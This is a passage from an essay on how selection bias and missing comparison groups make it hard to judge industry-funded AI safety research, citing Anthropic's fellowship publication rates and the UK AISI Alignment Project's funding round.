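All these cases became known because someone wanted to talk about them. Companies advertise successful programmes, researchers publish striking results, and journalists report dismissals. But when an academic abandons a joint project because a company stopped answering emails, usually nobody reports it.

Publicly known cases can greatly overstate how often partnerships succeed. Suppose companies and universities start 100 partnerships and half of them fail. If the public hears about 45 of the successes but only five of the failures, the success rate among known cases will be 90%.

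Anthropic's fellowship is unusual because the company gives publication figures for the whole group. More than 65% of its fellows have published work, so up to 35% haven't. Some are probably still writing, and others may have tried ideas that didn't work. An earlier version of the programme's page said over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The fall could reflect the programme's rapid growth, a different definition or papers that take longer to appear. Without a list of unfinished projects and why they weren't finished, readers can't tell whether the company ever discouraged one.

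Refusals are even harder to count. Stark's became news because he explained it to a reporter, but a professor who decides not to apply for company money leaves no record of that decision.

These cases also have no comparison group, so they show that each arrangement can produce good research but not how much the arrangement added. Cloud and Le might have discovered subliminal learning without Anthropic's money, or they might have spent the time on something more important. If OpenAI had not sold fine-tuning to the public, Betley and Evans might have found emergent misalignment in an open model a few months later, since other researchers soon reproduced it in small open models.

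Funders could learn what difference their grants make by tracking the applicants they turned down. UK AISI reports that the Alignment Project received over 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 or so shortlisted applicants who missed out were probably quite similar to those who were funded. In three years, someone could compare what the two groups had published, whether others had confirmed the results and whether any developer had used them. The comparison would be more reliable if the project chose by lottery among near-equal applicants in its next round. It still couldn't isolate the effect of company money, because the fund combines it with money from governments and charities.
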